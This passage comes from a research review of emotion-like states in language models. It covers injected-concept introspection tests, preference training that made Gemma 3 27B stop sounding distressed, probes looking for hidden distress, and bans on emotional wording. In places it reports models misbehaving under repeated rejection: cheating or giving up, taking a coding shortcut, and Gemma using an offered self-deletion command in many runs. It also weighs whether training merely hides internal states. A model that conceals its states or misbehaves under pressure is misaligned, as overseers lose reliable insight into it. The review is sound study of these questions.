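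This makes the missing reports a little less surprising. The direction Ferrara injected came from the late layers, where it responds more to harm aimed at other people. If the direction partly represents someone else's pain, "I am in pain" isn't obviously the right answer.

### Experiments with other injected concepts

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised this way of testing self-report in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes injecting known concepts into Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, although Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

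*Introspection or entropy?* reports that those two models detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the production models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so they weren't just inclined to say yes.

Ferrara's earlier study found that eight open-weight models reported changes to their activations no better than chance. The Claude models may be better at this because they are larger or because their training differed, but Ferrara's results can't show which.

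Experiments on smaller models need careful controls, because steering can make these models more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing "Did you detect an injected thought?" with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?". Steering made the model more likely to say yes to both kinds of question, and this shift explained the whole apparent detection effect. Ferrara's models mostly answered "nothing", so a bias toward yes can't explain their results.

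Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require a model to use information that isn't in its input and to represent its own states rather than merely react to them. They found that models can't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input, and suspect that the models only detect that something is unusual.

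*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes the more generous view that noticing an anomaly can count as introspection if the anomaly is internal, the model's report depends on it, and the injected vector doesn't simply push the model towards the answer.

The disagreement matters less for emotions, because a model that detects only that something is odd can't report whether it is desperate or calm. Identifying the state is harder, and Ferrara's models mostly failed at it.

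The result closest to Ferrara's comes from earlier work that Ferrara cites, which also used Qwen 2.5 32B. The model answered that no concept had been injected, but its intermediate layers contained signals of detection that weakened towards the final layers. This suggests that some models may begin to form a correct report and then lose it, although the pain experiments found no such signal for the word "pain".

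In *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, Kalfus (2026) first used a 975-word argument to persuade Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6 that language models can't feel emotions. Kalfus also fine-tuned Qwen to hold the same belief, and fine-tuned a control version to believe that it can't count letters.

The model then processed a fixed answer to an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, while Kalfus injected an emotion. Afterwards, Kalfus asked the model whether it had felt anything. Because the answer was written in advance, the steering couldn't leave clues in the text, as it could if the steered model wrote its own answer. Kalfus thinks the results may show some emotional introspection, but says they are no evidence about consciousness either way.

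Shiller reviewed a year of these experiments in *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) and repeated several on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are the leading companies' models, but outside researchers can't inject anything into them. Shiller therefore thinks it's up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different.

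## Training Gemma to stop expressing distress

Developers usually want to get rid of a model's distress, and the obvious way is to train the model to write more calmly. But the model may then only hide whatever produced the distress. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stop sounding distressed, then looked for distress inside it. They found much less than before the training, though their measure could have missed a hidden state.

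### Provoking distress

The researchers asked nine models questions and rejected each answer, over three to eight turns. Some questions were number puzzles with no solution, some were as easy as naming the capital of France, and some were requests real users had sent to chatbots. Each model produced 4,000 responses.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses from 0 to 10 by finding the most negative quote in each one and rating only that. "I am confused" would score 1 or 2, "i am going insane" 5 or 6, and the same phrase repeated over and over 9 or 10. A score of 5 or more counted as high frustration. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses, 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's. Claude made some mistakes. For example, it gave a 0 to a response that includes the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

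Over 70% of Gemma 27B's eight-turn runs showed high frustration, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Across all conditions, Gemma averaged 35%.

Being stuck on a puzzle wasn't enough to make Gemma express high frustration. When the user said "Okay" or "Continue" instead of rejecting the answer, the average frustration score stayed at about 1.7. When the user rejected the answers but the researchers blanked out Gemma's earlier replies, the average rose only to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14% of those responses expressed high frustration, compared with about 80% when Gemma could see its earlier replies. So rejection increases the frustration Gemma expresses, and seeing its own unhappy replies increases it much more.

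However, calm text doesn't keep Gemma calm for long. In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah rewrote the model's earlier replies to be calm and then resumed the rejections. The frustration score returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns.

### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only learned to predict text, and further training as an assistant, called post-training, turns it into an instruction-tuned model. Base models don't respond reliably to chat messages, so Soligo and colleagues had base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same unfinished replies.

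The researchers took 20 frustrated replies from Gemma and cut them off at the first emotional phrase. They also cut the puzzle replies after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared. Claude paraphrased the fragments to make them sound less like Gemma. Each model then continued every fragment 50 times, and the judge scored only the new text.

The three base models were broadly similar, and none averaged above 1.5 on the puzzles. After the neutral openings, high frustration appeared in 2% of continuations from base Gemma and 6% from instruction-tuned Gemma, but in none from instruction-tuned Qwen or OLMo. Google's post-training seems to have amplified the distress, while the other developers' reduced it. Post-training could have taught Gemma a style or strengthened a state, so the result doesn't favour either account.

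### Why preference training worked

To get calm examples, the researchers added reassurance to the prompts, which lowered Gemma's average score from 4.3 to 2. They kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 on every turn and deleted the reassurance before training.

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of the example replies more likely. Training Gemma on 650 calm responses and 500 ordinary ones didn't reduce its expressions of frustration. A second version, with examples in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased them.

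Length may be part of the reason. In one set of puzzles, the average response grew from 447 words to 836 after the first version and 1,074 after the second. Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer responses leave more room for emotion. The scoring rule would add to this effect, since the judge rates only the worst quote and a longer response contains more possible quotes.

Supervised training can reduce expressed frustration, though. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 of its own correct maths solutions, narrated calmly, and 1,500 examples of finding and fixing an error. This cut the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points. Neutral narration cut it by 1.20 points, and the difference wasn't significant, so the calm tone may not explain the improvement.

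Soligo and colleagues had much more success with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies:

1. Take a conversation $x$ in which the user has usually rejected earlier answers, a calm reply $y_c$ and a frustrated reply $y_f$.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_0$, for comparison.
3. Calculate how much more likely the model in training, $\pi$, makes each reply than the frozen copy does, and take the difference:

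$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_f \mid x)}.$$

4. Adjust the adapter's weights to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ is 0.1.

$m$ starts at 0. The loss falls as the calm reply gains probability relative to the frustrated one, and pairs that the model already separates well have less influence on further training. Supervised training only makes the calm reply more likely, whereas DPO also penalises the frustrated one. Both replies answer the same puzzle after the same number of turns, so the training mostly targets their differences.

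The frustrated replies in the 280 training pairs were fairly mild, and two-thirds of them scored only 3. After a single pass through the pairs, Gemma's average rate of high frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%. The rate also fell on the text questions, although all the training pairs were number puzzles. Gemma also expressed less negative emotion when an auditing model spent up to 20 turns trying to upset it.

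After training, the model did no worse on tests of maths, science, reasoning and emotional understanding. These scores don't show whether it would cheat or give up less often after repeated rejection.

### Looking for hidden distress

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them. They also found that post-training Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the activation of its "exasperated" and "enthusiastic" representations but increased that of "gloomy" and "broody", so making a model less excitable doesn't necessarily make it more cheerful.

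Soligo and colleagues checked in two ways whether DPO had only hidden Gemma's distress. If it had, Gemma's tone would have improved while its internal state stayed the same, which would be a single dissociation.

#### Which layers have to change

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and the researchers repeated the training with adapters on only some of them.

| Layers with adapters | Reduction in expressed frustration |
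|---|---|
| Last 20 | Insufficient |
| Last 30 | Close to adapters on all layers |
| 25–30 or 30–35 | Close to adapters on all layers |
| 20–25 or 35–40 | Slightly smaller |
| 40–50 | Minimal |

If the training had only changed Gemma's word choice just before output, adapters on the late layers should have been enough. Adapters on layers 40–50 reduced expressed distress less than adapters on half as many middle layers, so the number of adapters doesn't explain the result.

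This is good evidence against a superficial filter on the output. But the middle layers may determine the style of a reply before the later layers turn it into particular words. A change there could remove a distressed style even if no state behind it affected Gemma's choices, so this result does not rule out the mimicry account.

#### Reading emotion through the vocabulary

The second test used the model's own vocabulary. At its final layer, a language model compares the residual stream with a vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ to work out how likely that token is to come next. Soligo and colleagues made the same comparison at earlier layers, using about 1,200 tokens that name or describe anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear or sadness. Leaving out technical details, the score for an emotion with the set of tokens $T$ is

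$$E(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{w_t \cdot h - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of each token's score over 500 samples of ordinary chat. Over a long conversation, the scores of all tokens tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers also removed the part they could predict from random tokens.

The researchers measured the original Gemma and the trained model on the same frustrated responses, all written by the original, so a lower score in the trained model can't be due to calmer text. In one conversation, the original's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. Sadness later replaced anger as the text degenerated into rows of sad faces. In the trained model, neither score went above 0.2. Across 12 conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 in the original and 0.5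 in the trained model. In the original, they were already high before the first emotional word.

The model uses $w_t$ to produce words, so the score measures how strongly the activations favor *writing* emotional words, which DPO had just trained the model not to do. The score would probably fall even if only expression had changed. It also wouldn't detect a state that made Gemma more reckless without making emotional words more likely.

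The measure is also crude. It has no category for frustration or desperation. It may also partly reflect general agitation, since every emotion except joy was elevated in the original model, including surprise. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found that this kind of vocabulary reading is noisier in an earlier Gemma model than in Claude. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the only ground truth is the sentiment of the text.

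The two tests found no dissociation, which makes it unlikely that Gemma was just as distressed inside and only choosing calmer words at the end. They don't show whether the training removed a state that affects Gemma's choices, because the experiment didn't measure any choices.

### Probes and choices after other training

Jhaveri and colleagues did measure choices. They used probes that were trained on separate stories about setbacks and are less closely tied to the words the model is about to write. In the original Gemma, seven rejections raised the frustration and desperation readings by 1.21 and 1.42 standard deviations. The table shows how five fine-tuned versions differed from the original when they continued the same conversations containing rejections.

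| Training | Judged frustration (0–10) | Frustration probe | Desperation probe | Misbehavior (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error-fixing | −1.47 | −0.42 | −0.25 | −18.5 |
| Neutral solutions and error-fixing | −0.68 | −0.31 | −0.28 | −16.3 |
| Calm solutions only | −0.77 | −0.32 | −0.15 | −11.7 |
| Joyful persona | −2.02 | −0.66 | −0.37 | −29.2 |
| Documents that reframe failure | −1.19 | −1.07 | −0.43 | −39.1 |

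Desperation fell by at most 0.43, much less than the 1.42 that rejection had added. This is the closest anyone has come to finding an internal state that remains after such training. But these models didn't sound calm either. The original model's frustration score on these conversations was 4.63, and no version lowered it by more than about 2 points. Running the same probes on the DPO model, which does sound calm, would be a much better test for hidden distress.

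In the last two rows, the joyful persona improved the tone more, while the documents about failure reduced misbehavior more. Both interventions started from the same model and pushed in the same direction, so if the differences are real, a single state can't explain both. However, each version comes from one training run. The documents also made Gemma much worse at correcting errors, so they may have changed its behavior for reasons unrelated to frustration.

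In a more drastic test, Shah's system prompt gave Gemma a command it could use to delete itself if it got too frustrated. The user then rejected its answers for up to 20 turns. Gemma used the command in 49% of runs with maths puzzles and 36% of runs with ordinary requests. When the user accepted its answers, it almost never used the command.

Shah then used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond under pressure as it would without pressure. The training set contained 1,868 conversations full of rejections, each paired with a calm reply, usually the one Gemma gave when it saw the question alone. Afterwards, Gemma deleted itself in 0% of maths runs and 1.6% of other runs, and none of its replies at turn 20 expressed high frustration. Training on ordinary instructions reduced frustration somewhat but didn't stop the deletions.

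After this training, Gemma's choices did return to those of a model that had never failed, as the internal-state account predicts if training removes the state. The mimicry account can also explain this. The prompt offered the command to a *frustrated* model, so a model that no longer writes frustrated text would be less likely to continue with it. The training may also have taught Gemma to ignore rejection. After 13 rejections, one response from the trained model calmly worked through a sum about a bat and a ball. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, so the training changed much more than frustration. Shah didn't measure Gemma's internal state.

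*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) also trained against frustration under repeated rejection and found that objectives applied to the model's activations or attention failed. Targeting the internals directly is therefore not an easy solution to hidden distress.

### What the training left behind

DPO made Gemma much less likely to start a spiral of distress, but didn't reliably stop one that had already begun. When continuing extremely distressed text, the trained model showed high frustration 38% of the time, which was less than the original model but about the same as the base model. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) cites similar findings for other unwanted behavior, where fine-tuning made superficial changes and the model could still produce the behavior.

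Google's newer Gemma 4 recovers from distress better. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah replaced the model's first six replies with frustrated ones. Its frustration dropped sharply as soon as it wrote its own replies, and it never deleted itself. This test was easier because Gemma 4 could start a fresh reply instead of continuing a distressed one. Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed, so Gemma 4 may be more stable, or Google may have trained it to avoid frustrated wording.

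Soligo and colleagues trained only Gemma, which may be a poor model for studying hidden emotion. They point out that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest it can't manage its output strategically. It is also one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of hidden valence on choice.

Other models may carry more risk. Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through the training of OLMo-2-32B and found that it was nearly absent in the base model, small after supervised training, and close to full strength after DPO. The valence direction hardly changed, so the base model already represented good and bad states, and later training mainly taught it to act on them. This shows that preference training can strengthen the link between a hidden state and a model's choices, although OLMo's training was general post-training and not an attempt to make it calmer.

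## Changing emotional wording by instruction

Training a model to sound calm changes its weights, often in ways nobody intended. An instruction leaves the weights alone, so experimenters can tell the same model to stop writing emotionally and see what it does next. The most direct test of the two accounts would have three steps:

1. Induce a state, for example by rejecting the model's answers until it despairs.
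2. Forbid emotional wording from then on.
3. Offer the model a choice, and compare the result with an uninduced group under the same ban.

No published study appears to have done all three. Several have done one or two, and their problems show what a study that did all three would need.

### What the full experiment would compare

Psychologists run similar experiments on people. *Cognitive reappraisal and expressive suppression strategies role in the emotion regulation* defines *expressive suppression* as trying to hide or reduce the outward signs of an emotion. According to *Emotion regulation strategies modulate the effect of adverse childhood experiences*, suppression doesn't change how people feel and may strengthen the bodily response. But in *The influence of emotion regulation on convergent thinking under different cognitive loads*, people who suppressed their expressions reported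 less negative emotion than people who just watched the material. An instruction to hide an emotion might therefore also weaken it, so a test on models needs to measure the model's internal state as well as its choice.

It also needs four groups, as these invented rates of reckless choices show:

| Instruction (invented) | No induction | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20% | 40% |
| Ban on emotional wording | 28% | 40% |

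The ban alone raises recklessness by 8 points in the uninduced model but doesn't change it in the induced model. The induction therefore adds only 12 points under the ban, compared with 20 without it.

Detecting that 8-point difference takes a lot of data, because it combines four noisy rates. With 100 trials per group, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 points. Reducing the margin to 8 points would take about 500 trials per group.

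A prompt meant to induce an emotion also has to avoid changing what the model is allowed to do. In Usman's coding experiment, the "pressure" message told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. A model that then takes the shortcut may be responding to that permission rather than to the pressure.

### The closest experiment

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, came closest to the full design. They had models write a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without mentioning the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money overall because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall.

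The researchers tested four models, each with three ways of keeping track of earlier rounds, and ran each combination 18 times. On average, no emotion had a significant effect on how well the models played.

Anger did affect some combinations. With the simplest setup, an angry scene made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck (choose it three times in a row) about 11 rounds earlier. The p-value was 0.0003, small enough to remain significant after correcting for all 12 combinations. But in GPT-oss-20b, anger delayed settling. Neither change led to reliably better or worse choices in rounds 21 to 40.

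The cause of the Qwen result is unclear because the neutral group played the game without writing a scene, so the difference could come from having any story in the conversation. A better control group would write a dull scene under the same rule.

The ban also applied only to the scene, and the researchers didn't score the emotional tone of what the models wrote during the game. To check the induction, they had each model rate the pleasantness and intensity of the emotion in its scene. These ratings show that a model can recognise an angry scene, but not that it is in an anger-like state when it picks a deck.

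### How one line changed the tone

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (October 2025), Zhang and Zhong studied how language models represent and express emotion, but didn't measure the models' choices. They collected about 400,000 short texts, mostly Reddit comments and rewritten versions of them, and used Qwen3-32B to label each one as neutral or as one of six emotions. They then trained probes to recover the labels from the activations of seven smaller Qwen3 and LLaMA models.

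At the final layer, the probes' accuracy ranged from 72% in the smallest Qwen model to 81% in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 14% for guessing. Accuracy peaked before the final layer, reaching 80% three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B and 78% halfway through LLaMA 3.2-3B.

The labels are noisy, though. One of the paper's own examples of sadness is a message telling someone "you're amazing!!".

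Another probe tried to recover the user's original emotion from the model's activations during its reply. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens in a test that ran to 400. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had a lingering mood, because a long, soothing reply also suggests that the user was upset. Comparing this probe with one trained only on the text of the replies would show how much information the activations add.

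Zhang and Zhong then had Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B reply to users under no system prompt, the system prompt "You are very emotional", or the system prompt "You always remain calm and composed". Qwen3-32B classified the replies.

| Model and prompt | Sad users who got a sad reply | Neutral users who got a neutral reply | Sad replies that went to sad users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 56% | 83% | 50% |
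| Qwen, emotional | 95% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen, calm | 51% | 84% | 43% |
| LLaMA, none | 49% | 88% | 50% |
| LLaMA, emotional | 82% | 33% | 15% |
| LLaMA, calm | 51% | 83% | 44% |

With the emotional prompt, about 85% of the sad replies went to users who weren't sad. The prompt didn't strengthen every emotion. Qwen gave angry replies to 18% of angry users without a prompt but only 9% with the emotional one.

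The calm prompt changed little, probably because these models already sound restrained by default (a floor effect). Testing a ban on emotional wording therefore requires an induction strong enough to produce such wording when there is no ban.

### Why the representation can stay the same

A model can represent a user's sadness without writing sadly, much as a newsreader can understand a tragedy and report it in a level voice. As a simple illustration, suppose that $e$ measures how strongly the model represents sadness, and that $b$ measures how readily it writes in a sad tone. The probability of a sad reply might then be

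$$P(\text{sad reply}) = \sigma(e + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If the represented sadness is 0, raising $b$ from −2 to 2 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. A probe that reads the represented sadness would find no change at all.

Zhang and Zhong similarly distinguish between representing an emotion and having a policy for expressing it. Joy and surprise are close together in their probes' output, but without a prompt, Qwen gave joyful replies to 81% of joyful users and surprised replies to only 17% of surprised ones.

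An instruction could still change the representation. Zhang and Zhong put theirs before the user's message, so it can affect how the model processes that message. They didn't compare probe readings across the three prompts, so their results don't show whether "You are very emotional" changed the representation, the wording policy or both.

Putting the ban after the induction gives some control over this, because later text can't affect the activations already computed for the induction. The ban can only change how the model uses them later. In the full experiment, the ban should therefore come second, and researchers should read the internal state just before the choice.

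### Banned words and paraphrases

A model told not to use certain words can still express the same thing in other words. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The models described their training as a chaotic childhood and correction as punishment.

In one experiment, researchers told the models not to use or allude to terms such as "training", "fine tuning", "alignment" and "developers". Each condition had 25 sessions of seven questions, or 175 answers, which were coded blind to condition.

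| Content of the answer | No ban | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit training language | 17.1% (30 answers) | 1.1% (2) |
| Paraphrased training language | 22.3% (39) | 29.1% (51) |
| Punishment or shame | 42.3% (74) | 44.0% (77) |

The models still talked about their training despite the ban, but in other words, with phrases such as "iterative optimisation driven by external oversight". A word count would have shown a 93% drop and made the ban look successful.

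The increase in paraphrases could be chance ($P = 0.21$), and the prompt also invited them by telling the models to translate the forbidden ideas into everyday language. Shame stayed about the same, which is unsurprising because the ban didn't cover it. So the experiment shows that removing a vocabulary doesn't necessarily remove the content, not that models resist suppression. That alone is a problem for the full design, because a model forbidden to write "hopeless" can still write "There is no point in trying again."

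A broader instruction changed the wording more. When the researchers told the models to call themselves "the model", use "nonemotional language" and avoid psychiatric terms, none of the 175 answers contained punishment or shame, and 60% contained explicit training language. This is the closest the study came to banning emotional expression, but the instruction changed several things at once. This part of the study also had no later task, so it can't show whether the models' choices changed.

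Checking for emotional wording therefore takes more than a list of words. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of emotional scenes, is a useful example. A clinical psychologist wrote the scenes under a rule that excluded emotion words, their close synonyms, and phrases such as "lost his temper". The scenes were then checked against a dictionary of emotion words and with a program that scores sentiment.

Even those checks can miss a despairing sentence made of ordinary words, so people who don't know which texts came from the induced group should also read them and try to guess. With 200 texts, half from each group, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, give or take about 7 points. If the readers do clearly better, the ban hasn't fully suppressed the expression, and the remaining emotion in the text could be influencing the choice.

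### Forbidding an emotion means mentioning it

An instruction not to sound desperate introduces the idea of desperation into the conversation. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied this with 17 concepts, such as white bears, knives and violence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that left out each concept, asked for it or forbade it, and trained probes to detect the concept.

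At the layer with the largest difference, the average probe score was 0.16 when the prompt did not mention the concept, 0.76 when it asked for the concept, and 0.79 when it forbade it. These averages include the tokens of the instruction, which names the concept, so some of the increase is unavoidable. The score also rose when the ban described the concept without naming it, though a description also evokes the concept.

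Lindsey found a weaker version of this in Claude models, having measured how strongly the models represented a word while they wrote an unrelated sentence. The models represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to think about it, but still more strongly than at baseline.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that telling a model "do not mention X" can make X more likely to come next, especially after more text on the same topic. The effect varied by model, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

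The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how close the models' text was in meaning to the forbidden concept. Text written under the ban was slightly closer to the concept than text written with no ban, by 0.012, which looks like leakage. But it was further from the concept than text written under an unrelated ban, such as "Do not mention flowers", by about 0.012.

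Giving the uninduced group the same ban controls for the ban's mention of the emotion if the mention affects both groups equally. It might not, since a reminder of desperation could affect a model more when it has just failed eight times. So the experiment should also include induced and uninduced groups with an equally long ban on unrelated words. Khadangi and colleagues propose a similar control for their own study.

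Another option is to block the words without telling the model. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that held constant the output scores of 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying, such as "can't" and "Here". Steering along emotional directions then largely stopped affecting refusals.

The same method could keep emotion words out of a reply. But in that experiment, the fixed tokens were part of how the model refused, so fixing them interfered with the model's choice as well as its wording. An emotion experiment should avoid blocking words the model needs to state its decision. The model could also paraphrase the blocked words, so readers blind to the experimental condition would still have to check the text.

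### Sounding neutral and acting neutrally

A model told to write in a neutral, professional tone may also start acting like a careful professional. If it then stops cheating, the instruction may have changed its choices directly, without removing any emotional state.

In another experiment by Khadangi and colleagues, models answered GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Their average score was 13.1 after a warm therapy session, but 0.04 after a structured interview with instructions to avoid "emotional reassurance language". The models recognised the questionnaire in every session.

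The answers were single numbers, which left no room for emotional wording, yet they changed almost completely. The interview style may have changed an anxiety-like state, or the models may have inferred which answers suited the interview. These answers are self-reports rather than choices, and the two prompts also gave the models different roles. Still, an instruction about tone could affect choices in the same way.

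The basic control is again the uninduced group under the same ban. If its choices also become more cautious, the instruction is affecting choices directly. The uninduced model has to make the reckless choice sometimes without the ban, or a floor effect could hide this change.

Researchers could also vary the scope of the instruction. In one version, they would tell the model to use neutral wording without changing its decisions. In another, they would tell it to make cautious decisions but place no limits on wording. If the two versions change choices equally, the model is probably treating a request about style as a request about conduct.

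The cleanest solution may be to give the deciding model no instruction and have a second model rewrite each of its replies in neutral language before the next turn, in both the induced and uninduced groups. Gemma's distress returned after Shah stopped rewriting its replies, so the rewriting would have to continue until the model makes its choice, and the model would have to choose before writing anything else.

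## Emotional situations described without emotion words

If a text says that someone is terrified, a probe that seems to detect terror may be detecting the word "terrified" rather than a representation of a frightening situation. Many studies can't separate the two because their texts name the emotions.

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) compared texts with and without emotion words. The keyword-rich set contains 80 crowdsourced texts with phrases like "I was devastated". There are ten texts for each of eight emotions: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the keyword-free set of 96 short scenes, which evoke the same emotions without emotion words or descriptions of anyone's feelings. In one grief scene, a table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photo next to a small urn.

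Each scene has a neutral counterpart. In one pair from *AIPsy-Affect*, the larger set that Keeman later built from these scenes, the emotional version describes a father who finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, and the father adds the figures to a spreadsheet.

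Keeman tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Probes read the activations at the point where the model was about to name the emotion. The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random text from a category above a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

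| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight emotions, no emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

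The probes still distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly when the scenes contained no emotion words. They were somewhat worse at identifying which emotion a scene involved, especially in the smallest model.

Probes trained on one set also worked on the other, which they couldn't have done by detecting only emotion words. They scored 0.92 to 0.96 when trained on the keyword-free scenes and tested on the keyword-rich texts, and 0.81 to 0.94 the other way round.

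### One mechanism or two

Keeman concludes that the models have two separable mechanisms. One detects that a text is emotional, even when it has no emotion words. The other identifies which emotion it is and partly depends on such words.

But telling eight emotions apart may just be harder than telling an emotional scene from a routine one, and a score of 1.000 can hide a large loss of signal. Suppose a probe's scores for two groups of texts follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

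$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Now suppose that removing the emotion words halves every distance:

| Comparison (invented distances) | $d$ with emotion words | AUROC | $d$ without | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral | 12 | 1.000 | 6 | 1.000 |
| One emotion or the others | 4.24 | 0.999 | 2.12 | 0.933 |

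These distances reproduce the scores of Llama 1B instruct, although both signals weaken by the same proportion. A single mechanism with a weaker signal could therefore explain the table. It could also explain why detection peaks in the first 9–38% of the layers, since an easier distinction needs less processing.

A better test would make detection hard enough that it scored about 0.95 with emotion words, and then remove those words. If detection stayed at 0.95 while identification got worse, it would be more plausible that the two use separate mechanisms.

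Keeman also ran causal tests, but they don't settle the question. In one, activation patching, Keeman copied the model's activations from keyword-rich texts into its runs on keyword-free scenes. The patch succeeded in all 17 pairs where the two texts had different emotions, such as rage and grief. Only eight pairs had the same emotion, and the patch succeeded in six or seven of them, depending on the model.

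Keeman interprets the patch as adding a general signal that the text is emotional, which helps the model name the scene's own emotion. However, the paper counts a patch as successful if it shifts the model's answer towards the emotion of the text that supplied the activations. By that definition, a successful patch from a rage text into a grief scene pushed the model towards answering "rage", so the activations carried the specific emotion. The definition may also explain why patches between texts with the same emotion did worse, since a model that already answers "grief" can't shift much further towards it.

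In another test, Keeman switched off parts of single layers. Without the attention in layer 9, Llama 1B instruct lost 52.5% of its accuracy at naming emotions in keyword-rich texts and 91.7% in keyword-free scenes. In Gemma instruct, no single layer was critical for either set. The Llama result could again mean that the keyword-free task is harder and so easier to disrupt. A double dissociation between detection and identification would be better evidence for two mechanisms.

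### How well the neutral texts match

*AIPsy-Affect* has 192 high-intensity scenes written without emotion words, four for each combination of eight emotions and six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure. Keeman wrote a neutral version of each that keeps the same characters, objects and setting but replaces the threat, loss or betrayal with something routine. The two versions are similar in length and sentence structure. For example, the college fund scene has 82 words in its emotional version and 81 in its neutral one. The set also includes 48 moderate-intensity scenes, which have no neutral versions, and 48 vivid descriptions of things like a lathe cutting brass.

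Scenes without emotion words still contain other clues. A dictionary-based sentiment program scored the emotional scenes about three times as high for negative vocabulary as the neutral ones, because of words like "death" and "violations". *World Properties without World Models* detected emotions from such clues using averaged word vectors, so the same method might separate many of Keeman's pairs without a language model. Anthropic's Tylenol test avoids this problem, because only the dose changes.

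The probe might also detect vivid writing, so Keeman tested the Llama 1B instruct probe on 24 vivid but unemotional texts about subjects like watchmaking and tidal flats. It gave them an average 4% probability of being emotional and classified none as emotional. But these texts involve no human stakes or relationships, and the matched neutral scenes, which do include people, are plainer. Vivid scenes of people having an ordinary day would be a better control.

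Keeman also ran the scenes through a separate emotion classifier, which named the right emotion for 82.5% of keyword-rich texts but only 5.2% of keyword-free scenes. *AIPsy-Affect* presents this as more evidence that a model can detect emotion without identifying it. But random guessing among the classifier's seven labels would be right 14.3% of the time, so 5.2% suggests a bias towards wrong labels. The classifier leaned towards "disgust" for most of the emotions, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how much information the scenes contain.

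### Recognising an emotion and acting on it

A model can recognise grief in a scene without making different choices because of it. It may not even use the information for a closely related task. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports this second result in two small Qwen models.

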